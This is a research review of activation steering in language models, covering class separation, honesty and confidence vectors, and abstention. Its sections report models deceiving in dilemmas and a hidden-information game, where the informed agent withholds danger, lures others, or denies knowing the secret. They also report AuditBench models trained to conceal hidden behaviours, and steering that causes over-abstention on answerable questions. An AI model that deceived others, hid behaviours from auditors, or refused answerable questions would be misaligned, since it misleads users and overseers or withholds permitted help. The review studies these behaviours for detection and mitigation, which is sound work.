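| Token | Fears | Experts | Moods | Average of all five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the turn's header | 74.5% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
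| Marker that closes the header | 10.3% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen separately for each layer | 72.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Nearly all fears would count as unsteerable with the marker that closes the header, which the previous best method used. With the token two positions earlier, about three-quarters of them can be steered. For the last row, the researchers picked the token in each layer that attended most to the added instruction.

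Geometry could still matter even though the model's weights stayed the same throughout, because activations at different tokens are different points, and the classes may be better separated at some tokens than at others. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried choosing the token where the activations with and without the instruction were furthest apart, and this worked less well than using attention. But, as in other studies, they used raw distance without dividing by the spread.

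Their next change is more telling because it altered only the vector. Instead of labelling every prompt that contained the instruction as fully positive, they labelled each one by how much the chosen token attended to the instruction. The activations, and therefore the separation between the two halves, stayed the same, yet the success rate rose above 90%. The complete method, which also selects layers, reached about 95%, although in this model steering every layer worked best.

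The new labels probably help because the instruction matters more for some prompts than for others. Davarmanesh and colleagues compare asking someone who is afraid of snakes about their greatest fear with asking them the colour of the sky. Suppose an instruction moves half of the positive activations by a distance s and leaves the other half where they were, and that there is no other variation. The positive mean then moves by only s/2, and the positive class has a variance of s²/4, so

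CDNV = (s²/4 + 0) / (2 · s²/4) = 0.5

If every positive example had responded, CDNV would be zero and the steering vector would be twice as long. If the model responds in proportion to the shift, steerability would also be twice as high. In this example, one flaw in the contrast dataset both worsens separation and halves steerability, so neither has to cause the other.

### When the best layer moves but the score does not

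If separation makes steering work, then whenever new data change which layer is best separated, the best layer to steer should change to match. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) examined LayerNavigator, which scores each layer by adding a measure of class separation to a measure of how well the individual activation differences agree with the steering vector. They steered towards personas such as conscientiousness and religious belief.

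With the original questions, the score predicted the best layer well. For difference-of-means vectors, the top-scoring layer was within two layers of the best one in eight of the nine combinations of model and persona in Le and Le's main results. Le and Le then reworded the questions used to build the vectors by replacing words or introducing misspellings. They kept the meaning similar but searched for changes that made steering fail. The top-scoring layer moved by up to 17 layers according to their summary, although some of their averages reach 20. The largest shifts came from vectors based on the main direction of variation. For difference-of-means vectors, the average shift was between 0.7 and 6.7 layers.

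In one case, conscientiousness in Qwen3-14B, rewording the questions moved the best layer for steering much further than the highest-scoring layer. The highest-scoring layer moved by an average of 3 positions, but its distance from the best layer grew from 1 to 15, so the best layer must have moved by at least 11 positions on average. This is only weak evidence against separation as the direct cause of steerability, because the score mixes separation with agreement, and steering worked so poorly on the reworded questions that the best layer may have been little better than the others.

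### What a single score for each concept leaves out

Class separation is measured once per concept and layer, but steering towards the same concept can succeed on one prompt and fail on another. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcome for each prompt. They combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts in three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They steered with difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and linear-probe vectors at 18, producing 1.4 million answers. GPT-5-nano labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer makes sense).

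The useful range of strengths differed greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts, so a score for each concept could in principle capture much of the variation. But separation may not be the right score. Surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, were the hardest to steer towards. Across all strengths, difference-of-means steering succeeded in only 9% to 12% of cases for these features, compared with 20% to 30% for tone, personas and topics. Yet capital letters would plausibly give very well-separated classes, though Fan and colleagues did not measure this. Some surface features, such as "exactly 3 bullet points", also require counting, which a constant shift can hardly produce.

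The researchers let the steered model write up to six tokens, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model and compared the activations at several layers. A classifier made of many small decision trees used the differences to predict which of the three outcomes the full answer would have.

They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three outcomes and is 1 for perfect predictions. Always guessing the same outcome would give at most 0.33. For difference-of-means steering, the classifier reached about 0.8 on new prompts for concepts in its training data and about 0.7 on 30 concepts outside it. The first two generated tokens supplied more than three-quarters of the information it used. The direction in which steering changed the activations was more informative than the size of the change.

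The researchers also trained classifiers on only part of this information:

| Information available | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector and steering strength | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Early changes in the activations | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Everything | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

These are macro-F1 values for difference-of-means steering on unfamiliar concepts. Knowing how the model responds to a particular prompt therefore adds a good deal to knowing the vector's length and the steering strength. Fan and colleagues did not give the classifier a measure of class separation, so how much CDNV or d′ would add is unknown.

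The classifier also has an advantage over a measure of separation because it uses activations from a model that is already being steered. It detects the vector's first effects, much as the slope of the logit difference at zero strength does, but does not explain why steering works on some prompts and not others. Still, using its predictions to choose the steering strength for each prompt achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens.

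### An experiment that would decide

The direct way to test whether separation causes steerability is to change the separation and measure whether steerability changes too. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a similar experiment for future work, in which chosen representations are strengthened or weakened during training. It also cites a 2024 method that repeatedly removes the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse more robustly. Training can evidently change representations of this kind.

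A researcher would make two copies of one model and fine-tune only the layers up to the one where steering takes place. One copy would learn to tighten the two classes along the steering vector and the other to loosen them. The training loss could be

L = L_text + a(s − s\*)² + b‖v − v₀‖² + c(g − g₀)²

where L_text is the ordinary loss on text, s is the spread of the classes along the steering vector and s\* is the chosen target for that spread. The third term keeps the steering vector v close to the original v₀, so that a change in its length cannot produce the result. In the last term, g is the output alignment of v and g₀ is its original value. The numbers a, b and c set the weight of each term.

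The researcher should measure g with a Jacobian averaged over unrelated texts. If the researcher measured g on the test prompts, it would nearly equal steerability, and holding g fixed would also hold the result fixed.

Both copies would then receive the same steering vector on the same questions. If separation directly causes steerability, the tighter copy should steer better. Under the other three explanations, the copies should steer equally well, because both have the same vector, dataset, layer and amount of training. A third copy, fine-tuned to tighten two random halves of the examples, would show how much fine-tuning alone changes steerability.

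The researcher should record both the slope and how many answers flip. In the idealised last layer, better separation flips more answers but leaves the slope unchanged. If the experiment gave the same result, separation would make steering more reliable but would not explain the published correlations, which concern the slope.

A cheaper version needs no training. For an example of class k, let u be the steering vector rescaled to length 1. Before steering, one replaces the activation h with

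h − ½[u·(h − μₖ)]u

Halving each example's distance from its class mean along the vector doubles d′ without changing the class means, the steering vector or the model's weights. This requires knowing the class of every input, so it isn't useful as a steering method, but it would show whether the spread along the vector matters.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run either version, or to have measured all four properties of neural collapse and steerability on the same concepts. The studies of separation left out output alignment, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* left out CDNV and d′. Since two classes always form a simplex, the full comparison would need at least three mutually exclusive classes with known output tokens. Wu and colleagues steered between 15 tools that meet both conditions, and they built their steering vectors from the same class means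 needed to measure collapse.

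## What honesty shows

Tools suit such an experiment because each has its own name and a request usually calls for only one. Honesty is harder to sort into classes, because an answer can be partly honest and no particular word makes it so. Researchers have to decide which answers count as honest or dishonest before they can test whether each class is tightly clustered.

### Truth, belief and misleading answers

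A contrast dataset for honesty could set true statements against false ones, sincere statements against insincere ones, or open answers against misleading ones. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate truth from sincerity formally. Suppose someone asks an AI system for the value of a variable Y. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the system's own model of the world:

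P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations) for every other value ŷ

A weather system that does not know its wind gauge has jammed can therefore be honest but not truthful when it reports no wind.

For a capable enough system with enough information, the two properties coincide. Correct training labels don't guarantee honesty, because the system may learn to predict what its evaluator would accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour cannot rule this out under two conditions: the evaluator would make mistakes on questions outside the training set, and training does not favour one equally capable system over another. Their theorem is about training, but a contrast dataset has a similar ambiguity. If people can check every example, the difference of means may mix what the model believes with what people would accept.

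A speaker can also mislead without saying anything false. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) retell the story of St Athanasius, whose persecutors met him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied "Not far away", which was true and which he believed, and rowed past.

On their account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives them good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate in what they are doing together. In conversation, this means giving the information the listener needs, having adequate evidence for what one says, staying relevant and being clear. A speaker can fall short of each by a little or a lot, for example by leaving something out, burying it in detail or changing the subject. The only all-or-nothing rule is not to say what one believes to be false.

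Howard and Laskowski, whose work Nejati-Mehr and colleagues build on, don't treat honesty as a matter of degree. They call an act honest if it meets the trust the other person is already entitled to. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues object that people can be more honest than anyone could demand, as when a man points out that a contract gives him 17% of his partner's profits instead of the 16% they agreed on. Even an all-or-nothing standard would not guarantee two natural clusters, since a speaker can breach it by lying, withholding information or breaking a promise.

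Honesty also depends on the listener. Moritz tells two friends to meet at 16:15. One knows that he means 16:30 and named the earlier time because the other is always late. The same sentence is honest towards one friend and dishonest towards the other, so a single position along an honesty direction could not describe it.

### How truth becomes linearly readable

The truth of a simple factual statement comes closest to a division into two classes, and language models learn to separate true statements from false ones even though nobody labels them during pretraining. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that the separation arises because false statements tend to occur together, so a model that recognises one can better predict the next. In a collection of annotated news articles, about 2% of the events with a definite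 label had not happened. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

The test used a one-layer transformer and sequences of two subject-attribute pairs, which stand for facts such as a country's capital. In 99% of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The model memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe could tell true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the model began to assign less probability to its memorised answer after a false statement.

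In a simplified version of this model, the separation comes from cancellation. The model combines the attribute it predicts with the one in its input. If they match, parts of their vectors cancel and the activation is shorter. Rescaling then turns this difference in length into a difference in direction, which a linear probe can detect.

Ravfogel and colleagues also examined 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on web text. Each test had four factual statements. The first three, which served as context, were either all true or all false. The table gives the share of final statements the model completed correctly and the AUC of a probe for whether the context was true. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random true context above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

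| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 (final) | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Memorisation and separation overlapped in time here, whereas the small model had two clear phases. The researchers found no evidence that rescaling caused the separation. If both classes were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUC of 0.831 would correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 along the probe's direction. The classes therefore still overlap considerably at the end of training.

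The direction also affects what a model writes. In Llama 3 8B, the correct answer to a sentence about which language a person speaks was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences of the same kind than after true ones. Adding three times the difference between the true and false means at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. But truth in these experiments amounts to agreement with what the training data usually contain. A model that sincerely repeats a common misconception could fall on the true side, and so could a speaker who misleads with a true statement, as Athanasius did.

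### Unequal regions for honest and deceptive answers

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) argue that deceptive answers occupy narrower and less stable regions than honest ones, whereas neural collapse would make every class equally tight. They gave several open models dilemmas, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a colleague's work, in which honesty could cost from $1,000 to $100,000. The models recommended the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and usually more often after reasoning.

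The researchers then tested how stable the answers were by rewording the dilemmas, sampling new reasoning, and adding random noise, about 2% of an activation's length, to the activations at each generated token. With each method, deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones more often than the reverse. The researchers also stopped the reasoning after every sentence and asked for an immediate answer. In Gemma 3 4B, unbroken runs of deceptive answers were shorter than runs of honest ones.

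The resampling result is weak evidence about geometry. Suppose a model answers a dilemma honestly with probability p. In two independent samples, a deceptive answer followed by an honest one has probability (1 − p)p, the same as the reverse order. Flips in the two directions are therefore equally common overall. But if 80% of answers are honest, deceptive answers are a quarter as common as honest ones, so their flip rate must be four times as high. The same reasoning applies to rewording unless the original wording is special in some way.

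Another test avoids this problem by comparing equal numbers of honest and deceptive pairs. Yuan and colleagues took the last-layer activations from two reasoning traces that led to the same recommendation and moved gradually from one to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the recommendation stayed above 50% probability along all 192 paths between honest activations but along only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive ones. In Qwen 3 4B, it stayed above 50% along every path of both kinds, and a small difference appeared only when the researchers added strong noise, with 90% of honest paths and 85% of deceptive paths staying above 50%.

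Pairs of honest activations in Gemma 3 12B had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for deceptive pairs. For vectors rescaled to length 1, the variance of a class is 1 minus the average cosine between random pairs, which gives an estimated variance of 0.12 for the deceptive class and 0.06 for the honest class. Deceptive activations can be more scattered and still occupy narrow regions if they form several small islands, as Yuan and colleagues suggest.

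When a class forms several separate groups, its mean may lie in none of them, which matters for a steering vector drawn between two class means. Suppose deceptive activations form two small groups, at −1 and +1 on an axis perpendicular to the steering vector, while honest activations fill the whole range from −1.5 to 1.5. Both means are at 0 on this axis. Adding the vector to a deceptive activation at +1 leaves it at +1, well inside the honest range. Subtracting the vector from an honest activation at 0 moves it into the gap between the deceptive groups. The vector would therefore steer reliably towards honesty but poorly towards deception. Neither CDNV nor d′ can detect this difference between directions, because both stay the same when the two classes are swapped.

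Yuan and colleagues did not steer their models, so this asymmetry is a prediction. They also measured which option a model recommends, and a model that recommends honesty may still deceive when it acts for itself.

### Moving only the tokens on the dishonest side

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested honesty steering in unusually varied settings. For each of 50 training scenarios, they gave the model a role and told it about a failure, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asked about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. A reply that left out the failure counted as dishonest.

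They averaged the activations over each response and trained a linear classifier to separate the two classes. The classifier gives a direction u of length 1 and a threshold m. During generation, the method checks each token's position h·u along this direction. If the position is below m, it replaces the activation with

h + (s − h·u)u, where s = μ₊ + kσ₊

μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest positions, and k sets how far beyond the honest mean the token should go. The method leaves tokens above the threshold unchanged. It moves all the others to the same position along u, which imposes something like variability collapse in one dimension, whereas ordinary steering preserves the spread of the activations.

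In Llama 3.3 70B, a judge model scored 112 new scenarios for honesty and coherence from 0 to 100:

| Instruction and steering | Honesty | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest instruction, no steering | 93 | 95 |
| Dishonest instruction, no steering | 24 | 94 |
| Dishonest instruction, same vector added to every token | 75 | 89 |
| Dishonest instruction, low tokens moved to the target | 77 | 87 |

Choosing which tokens to steer hardly improved honesty. It mainly helped protect other abilities and reduce repetition in long conversations, though only partly. In Llama, much neutral text fell near or below the threshold, so the method changed ordinary answers and made them worse.

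The gain also depended on steering the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the response tokens, honesty reached just 42. The vector may therefore work partly by weakening the instruction to deceive as the model reads it.

Three further tests used the same honesty vector without instructions from the training scenarios:

- **MASK** is a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. The honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2%.
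- **Among Us** is a game in which impostors lie to their crewmates. Steering only the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95%. Impostors who simply played worse would also lose more often, so the win rate is an indirect measure of honesty.
- **AuditBench** contains 56 models with one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as opposition to AI regulation, as *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes. According to *AuditBench* (2026), such models often confessed when asked, so the developers trained them not to. On two groups of these models, an investigator using the vector discovered about 80% to 90% of the hidden behaviours, compared with about 40% using an earlier honesty-steering tool.

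The AuditBench result is the hardest to explain by saying that steering weakened an instruction, because the concealment came from training. It also shows that a vector from the original model still works on the fine-tuned model.

### A game with a secret

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) applied the method in a game where nobody tells the model to deceive. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. One room is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. The others contain food, worth two points to an agent alone there and one point each to two agents who share. Only one agent, the "informed agent", knows which room is deadly. Each agent aims to maximise its own score.

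The informed agent was Qwen3.6-27B, steered at layer 32 with vectors that Herbster and colleagues had extracted for that model. The other three were copies of Gemma 4 31B. Three judge models labelled the messages, and fixed rules then classified each run. A run counted as deceptive if the informed agent lied, lured another agent towards the death room or withheld the danger. Mixed runs contained both honest and deceptive behaviour. Each condition had 49 runs:

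| Steering | Deceptive | Mixed | Honest | Another agent entered the death room | Informed agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 6% | 8% | 92% | 1.80 |
| k = 0 | 67% | 16% | 16% | 80% | 1.76 |
| k = 12 | 35% | 24% | 41% | 69% | 1.71 |
| k = 24 | 4% | 29% | 67% | 12% | 1.33 |
| k = 36 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 0% | 1.27 |

None of the 49 runs at k = 36 was deceptive, but the true rate of deceptive runs could still be as high as about 7%. Four of the 49 were mixed, so some deception remained.

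Moderate steering led to more mixed behaviour, in which the model often directed someone towards the death room and disclosed the danger later. It did not increase intermediate openness, such as hinting that a room was risky without saying why. Such hints occurred in five runs at k = 0, one at k = 12 and none at higher settings.

The informed agent scored fewer points when it was honest. It had a food room to itself in 80% of unsteered runs but in only 27% of runs at k = 36. Casey and colleagues attribute this mainly to the warnings, since the other agents could act on them before the slower informed agent had secured a room. They cannot rule out some loss of ability, although every choice of room registered and no game action failed.

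They did find that the model became less coherent outside the reported games, which limited its private notes to 300 characters. When they replayed one recorded game without this limit, the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 0.1% to 9.8% at k = 36. In one turn, the model repeated a block of four sentences for 976 tokens. Adversarial honesty training of the same model produced no such repetition in the replay and left 6% of the runs deceptive.

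### How far apart the classes were

The honest and dishonest training examples for Qwen3.6-27B did not overlap at all at layer 32. Their mean positions along u were 2.617 and −2.762, so the gap was 5.379. The honest standard deviation was 0.549, which gives

5.379 / 0.549 ≈ 9.8

If the dishonest examples had the same spread, d′ would be about 9.8. Collapse is a stricter condition because it also depends on the spread in every other direction.

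The figure is probably too high because it comes from the same examples used to train the classifier, as in Braun's test of learned directions. Casey and colleagues also collected new text from 12 prompts that pressured the model to lie, half of it under an honest instruction and half under a dishonest one. Along the same direction, the honest and dishonest means were only 1.49 standard deviations apart, and 29% of honest tokens fell below the threshold. Part of the drop occurs because single tokens vary more than averages over whole responses. The rest probably comes from the change of subject.

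The game results also do not fit a simple two-class picture. At k = 0, the method moves dishonest tokens exactly to the honest mean, but two-thirds of runs were still deceptive. In a collapsed layer, that move would be enough to make the model answer honestly.

At k = 36, the target position is 2.617 + 36 × 0.549, or about 22.4. Steering to it moves a token at the dishonest mean by 4.7 times the gap between the classes. The target is about 11 standard deviations above the honest average for single tokens in the new text, so steering did not succeed by placing activations among honest ones. The later layers evidently respond to this direction well beyond the range of the training examples, which fits the output view better than the separation view.

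### Classes that come from the dataset

The prompts also helped to create the clean separation. The researchers told the model either to report or to deflect, then labelled its responses accordingly. The tight clusters may therefore reflect the two instructions, or the difference between admitting a failure and avoiding the subject, rather than honesty in general. The Llama result suggests this, because neutral text fell on the dishonest side even though an ordinary answer to an exam question is not dishonest. The classifier was trained on only two kinds of response and had to assign everything else to one of them.

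The format of the examples matters too. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compares honesty vectors computed as ordinary differences of means from seven formats of contrast data. In a Llama model, the average rate of honest responses differed by 29.5 percentage points between the best and worst formats. With the worst pairing of construction and test formats, the rate ranged from 15.4% to 72.4% across models. If the vectors captured honesty independently of their examples, the format should make little difference.

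On the other hand, a vector that described only the prompts probably would not have worked in the game. This vector came from conversations about the model's own failures, yet it made the model warn others about a room. In both situations, the model has information the listener needs and a reason to withhold it. "Readiness to disclose" may be a better name than "honesty" for what the vector represents.

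The forms of deception in the game support this reading. Without steering, 29 runs counted as withholding the danger, 13 as luring another agent, and none as making false statements about a room or the agent's own knowledge. The unsteered model did sometimes say false things. In one run that counted as an honest hint, it knew the death room but told the others that "we don't know which is the death room". The vector eliminated withholding and luring as the main behaviour of a run, but the game hardly shows whether it also prevents lies, because no unsteered runs were in the false-statement category. MASK provides some evidence about lies, but there the pressure to lie comes from the prompt.

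Another version of the game would be a better test. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew the secret, 42 of 392 runs with frontier models were classified as containing false statements, usually because the informed agent denied knowing it. The researchers did not try steering in that version.

It is also debatable whether withholding in such a game is dishonest. Casey and colleagues count it as deception because it leaves others with an incomplete picture. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that a bluff in poker violates the norms of assertion but not those of the game. A vector that promotes disclosure cannot reflect this distinction, and it might also lead a model to reveal a secret it had good reason to keep.

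These experiments did not isolate true but misleading answers like that of Athanasius, important facts buried in detail, or statements that mislead only one of several listeners. Sycophancy is another gap, which Herbster and colleagues leave to future work. A sycophantic speaker may believe the flattery, so a disclosure vector would have nothing hidden to reveal. It would also be useful to test cases where a user wrongly accuses the model of a mistake. The honest answer is then a denial, but a vector built from admissions of failure might push the model towards a false confession.

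## What caution, confidence and abstention show

Like honesty, caution comes in degrees, but it often leads to a binary choice between answering and abstaining. This makes it a good test of whether steering needs clusters. If a model represented the questions it answers and the questions it declines as two tight groups, a steering vector would have no visible effect until it was strong enough to move one group across the boundary, when nearly all answers in that group would change at once. If the model instead had a continuous level of confidence and abstained below some threshold, each increase in steering strength would move a few more questions across the threshold. The output is binary in both cases, so the way to distinguish them is to measure how the abstention rate changes with steering strength.

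Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found signs of such a threshold. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, first without and then with an option to abstain. Its calibrated confidence was the probability it gave its chosen answer in the first round, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. In the second round, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and each further 10 percentage points of confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

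### Steering confidence in Gemma 3

To test whether confidence causes this behaviour, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They built the vector as follows:

1. Keep only the questions that Gemma answered correctly although it could have abstained.
2. For each question, compute the margin, which is the probability of the most likely answer minus the probability of the abstention option.
3. From the 75 questions with the highest margins and the 75 with the lowest, choose 25 each, so that the four answer positions are about equally common in both groups. Average confidence was 0.64 in the first group and 0.29 in the second.
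4. Subtract the mean activation of the low-margin group from that of the high-margin group, at the last token of the prompt, and rescale the result to 3% of the typical activation length at that layer.

They then added this vector to the activations for 500 other questions, at strengths from −2 to 2. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions. The abstention rate, averaged over layers 30 to 40, was 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The effect peaked at layer 31, an intermediate layer.

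Between the two extremes, correct answers rose from about 20% to 50% of all questions, and wrong answers rose from about 14% to 43%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, so it did not become better at recognising its own mistakes.

Gemma had answered every question in both groups, so the vector captures variation within the "answer" class, not the difference between an "answer" cluster and an "abstain" cluster. Steering worked here because of that variation. If all answered questions had collapsed to one point, the two group means would have been identical and the vector would have been zero.

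Whether the vector represents confidence is less certain. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, so the vector may partly represent reluctance to answer. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible intermediate steps, attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstention option to the real answers. But Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstention was more probable than every answer. The supposed intermediate step is therefore nearly the same as the outcome.

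### A smooth response to steering strength

The abstention rate fell almost linearly with steering strength, with a correlation of −0.99. If the rate had dropped in a single jump, the correlation would have been no stronger than about −0.91 at the strengths tested. The rates also fit a single bell-shaped distribution of questions along the confidence direction. If a fixed threshold puts 28.2% of that distribution on the abstaining side, shifting the distribution 1.0 standard deviations toward abstention gives 66.5%, and shifting it 0.9 away gives 7.0%. Equal steering in opposite directions therefore moved the questions by nearly equal distances.

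The smooth curve rules out complete collapse into two points, but not two broad, overlapping clusters, which would also produce one. Averaging over eleven layers smooths the curve further, because a jump could occur at a different steering strength in each layer. Checking whether the questions closest to the threshold change first would be more informative.

Stated confidence avoids part of this problem because the output comes in degrees. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked three models how confident they were, from 0% to 100%, that they could answer a question. To build the vector, they asked each question under 11 instructions that called for different levels of confidence and compared high and low ratings of the same question. In Llama 3.1 8B, average stated confidence on mathematics problems rose fairly evenly with steering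 strength, from 18% at −0.75 to 45% without steering and 86% at 0.75.

A vector built only from mathematics problems also worked on trivia questions, where it moved Llama's stated confidence from 6% to 77% over the same range. It moved Qwen2.5-7B's only from 53% to 64%. This steering was very strong, since a strength of 0.75 adds a vector three-quarters as long as a typical activation. The longest vector in the abstention experiment was 6% of that length.

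Clusters do appear in a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), the model answered questions and later decided whether to keep each answer or replace it with "I don't know". A linear probe on the activation just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to decide, predicted this decision with an AUC of 0.94. Along the probe's direction, the activations formed two groups whose centres were 3.06 standard deviations apart. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the questions, and Gemma abstained on 15.3%.

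The separation may be somewhat smaller than the d′ of 3.06, since an AUC of 0.94 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2 for two Gaussian classes with equal spread. The AUC comes from questions held back from training, whereas the 3.06 may partly reflect questions used to fit the probe. Still, a model can apparently turn graded evidence into a nearly yes-or-no state well before it acts. Steering worked both in Gemma 4 and in Gemma 3, where the response was smooth, so the behaviour does not seem to depend on one particular arrangement.

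### Several directions behind one word

"Confidence" can mean the rating a model gives its own answer (stated confidence) or the probability it assigned to that answer. Kumaran built a vector for each meaning from the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring questions. The two vectors had cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 across layers 31 to 40 in Gemma 4, while the similarity reached about 0.80 in Gemma 3. Moving an activation one unit along the stated-confidence vector therefore moves it about 0.8 units along the other vector in Gemma 3, but less than half a unit in Gemma 4.

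Each vector has a part that the other lacks. When Kumaran removed the shared component in Gemma 4, what remained of each vector still changed how often the model abstained. Lowering stated confidence had a clear effect and raising it had a smaller one, perhaps because Gemma 4 already rarely abstained. Kumaran did not try this in Gemma 3, where the vectors overlap so much that the remainders would be hard to interpret.

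Whether the answer is correct is a separate question. In Gemma 4, the probe direction for correctness was almost perpendicular to the one for the later decision, with a cosine of −0.01. Across eight models, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was correct.

Miao and Ungar likewise found a cosine below 0.04 between probes for accuracy and for stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B, but the result depended on the method and the prompt. With differences of means instead of probes, the cosine reached 0.26. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in a single response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. In that setting, steering stated confidence also reduced accuracy.

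A diffuse concept can therefore have several directions and several CDNV values, even within one layer. A researcher who builds a "confidence" vector may make a model sound surer or answer more often without making it more accurate. A low CDNV for stated confidence does not measure how well the activations separate right answers from wrong ones. The overlap between the two kinds of confidence also differs between two generations of the same model family, so a vector that changes both in one model may change mainly one in the next.

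### Different reasons to abstain

Abstention also has several causes. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared ambiguous questions, questions about things the model cannot know, and harmful requests. Each kind's vector came from 64 matched pairs that shared a template and differed only in the phrase that gives a reason to abstain. For example, "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" becomes ambiguous without the year, and a question about the author of *Pride and Prejudice* becomes unanswerable if the title is replaced with that of an invented novel.

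Itai and colleagues rescaled each vector to length 1, added it to Qwen3-4B's activations at a strength of 16 and tested it on 128 further pairs of each kind. In the middle layers, adding the vectors made the model abstain more often on ambiguous and unanswerable questions, and subtracting them had the opposite effect. Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect. Adding the vectors also made the model decline questions it should have answered, which they call over-abstention. A direction also exists for harmful requests.

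Class separation explains only part of this. The researchers measured it by the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between the class means with the variance within the classes. For missing knowledge, the ratio peaked at 1.15 in layer 23, near the layers where steering worked best. That corresponds to a CDNV of about 0.43 if they used total variances, or a d′ of about 1.5 if they measured only along the line between the means. Both values are far from collapse. For ambiguous questions, steering worked best at layer 20, although the ratio did not rise notably in the middle layers. A vector can therefore start to work at a certain depth without a notable increase in separation there, perhaps because its alignment with the output through the later layers improves.

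The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.19 at their most effective layers. These values are small but above chance, since random vectors in this model typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero. This overlap was enough for steering one kind of abstention to affect another. When asked who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, the model at first replied that no such country exists. After the researchers subtracted the vector for ambiguity, it named a real novelist as the author.

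### Matched pairs and unrelated groups

The most useful result from Itai and colleagues is that vectors built from matched pairs had larger effects than vectors built in a common, easier way, from two groups of questions with no shared templates. For missing knowledge, one of these groups came from a dataset about fictional things and the other from a dataset of real search queries. Both methods used 64 examples per group. The advantage of matched pairs held for every kind of abstention, in both directions, and whether or not the model reasoned before answering. All the vectors had the same length, so the advantage must come from their direction.

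Two things may exaggerate this advantage. The researchers built the test questions in the same way as the matched pairs, which favours the matched vectors. Also, with only 64 examples, chance differences in topic between unrelated groups do not fully cancel, whereas matching removes most of them. For ambiguity, the researchers had 1,199 examples per group, so a comparison using all of them would show how much of the advantage comes from chance.

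Groups that differ in irrelevant ways may also look better separated. Suppose activations vary in four dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. In matched pairs, the positive and negative means differ by 1 along the concept's direction. In unrelated groups, the means differ by that same amount and also by 2 along a perpendicular direction that represents topic.

| | Matched pairs | Unrelated groups |
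|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 1 | 2.24 |
| CDNV | 1 | 0.2 |
| d′ | 2 | 4.5 |
| Cosine between vector and concept | 1 | 0.45 |

Every measure of separation improves, but a vector of fixed length moves the activation less than half as far along the concept. Itai and colleagues published Fisher ratios only for the matched pairs, so we don't know whether their unrelated groups really were farther apart.

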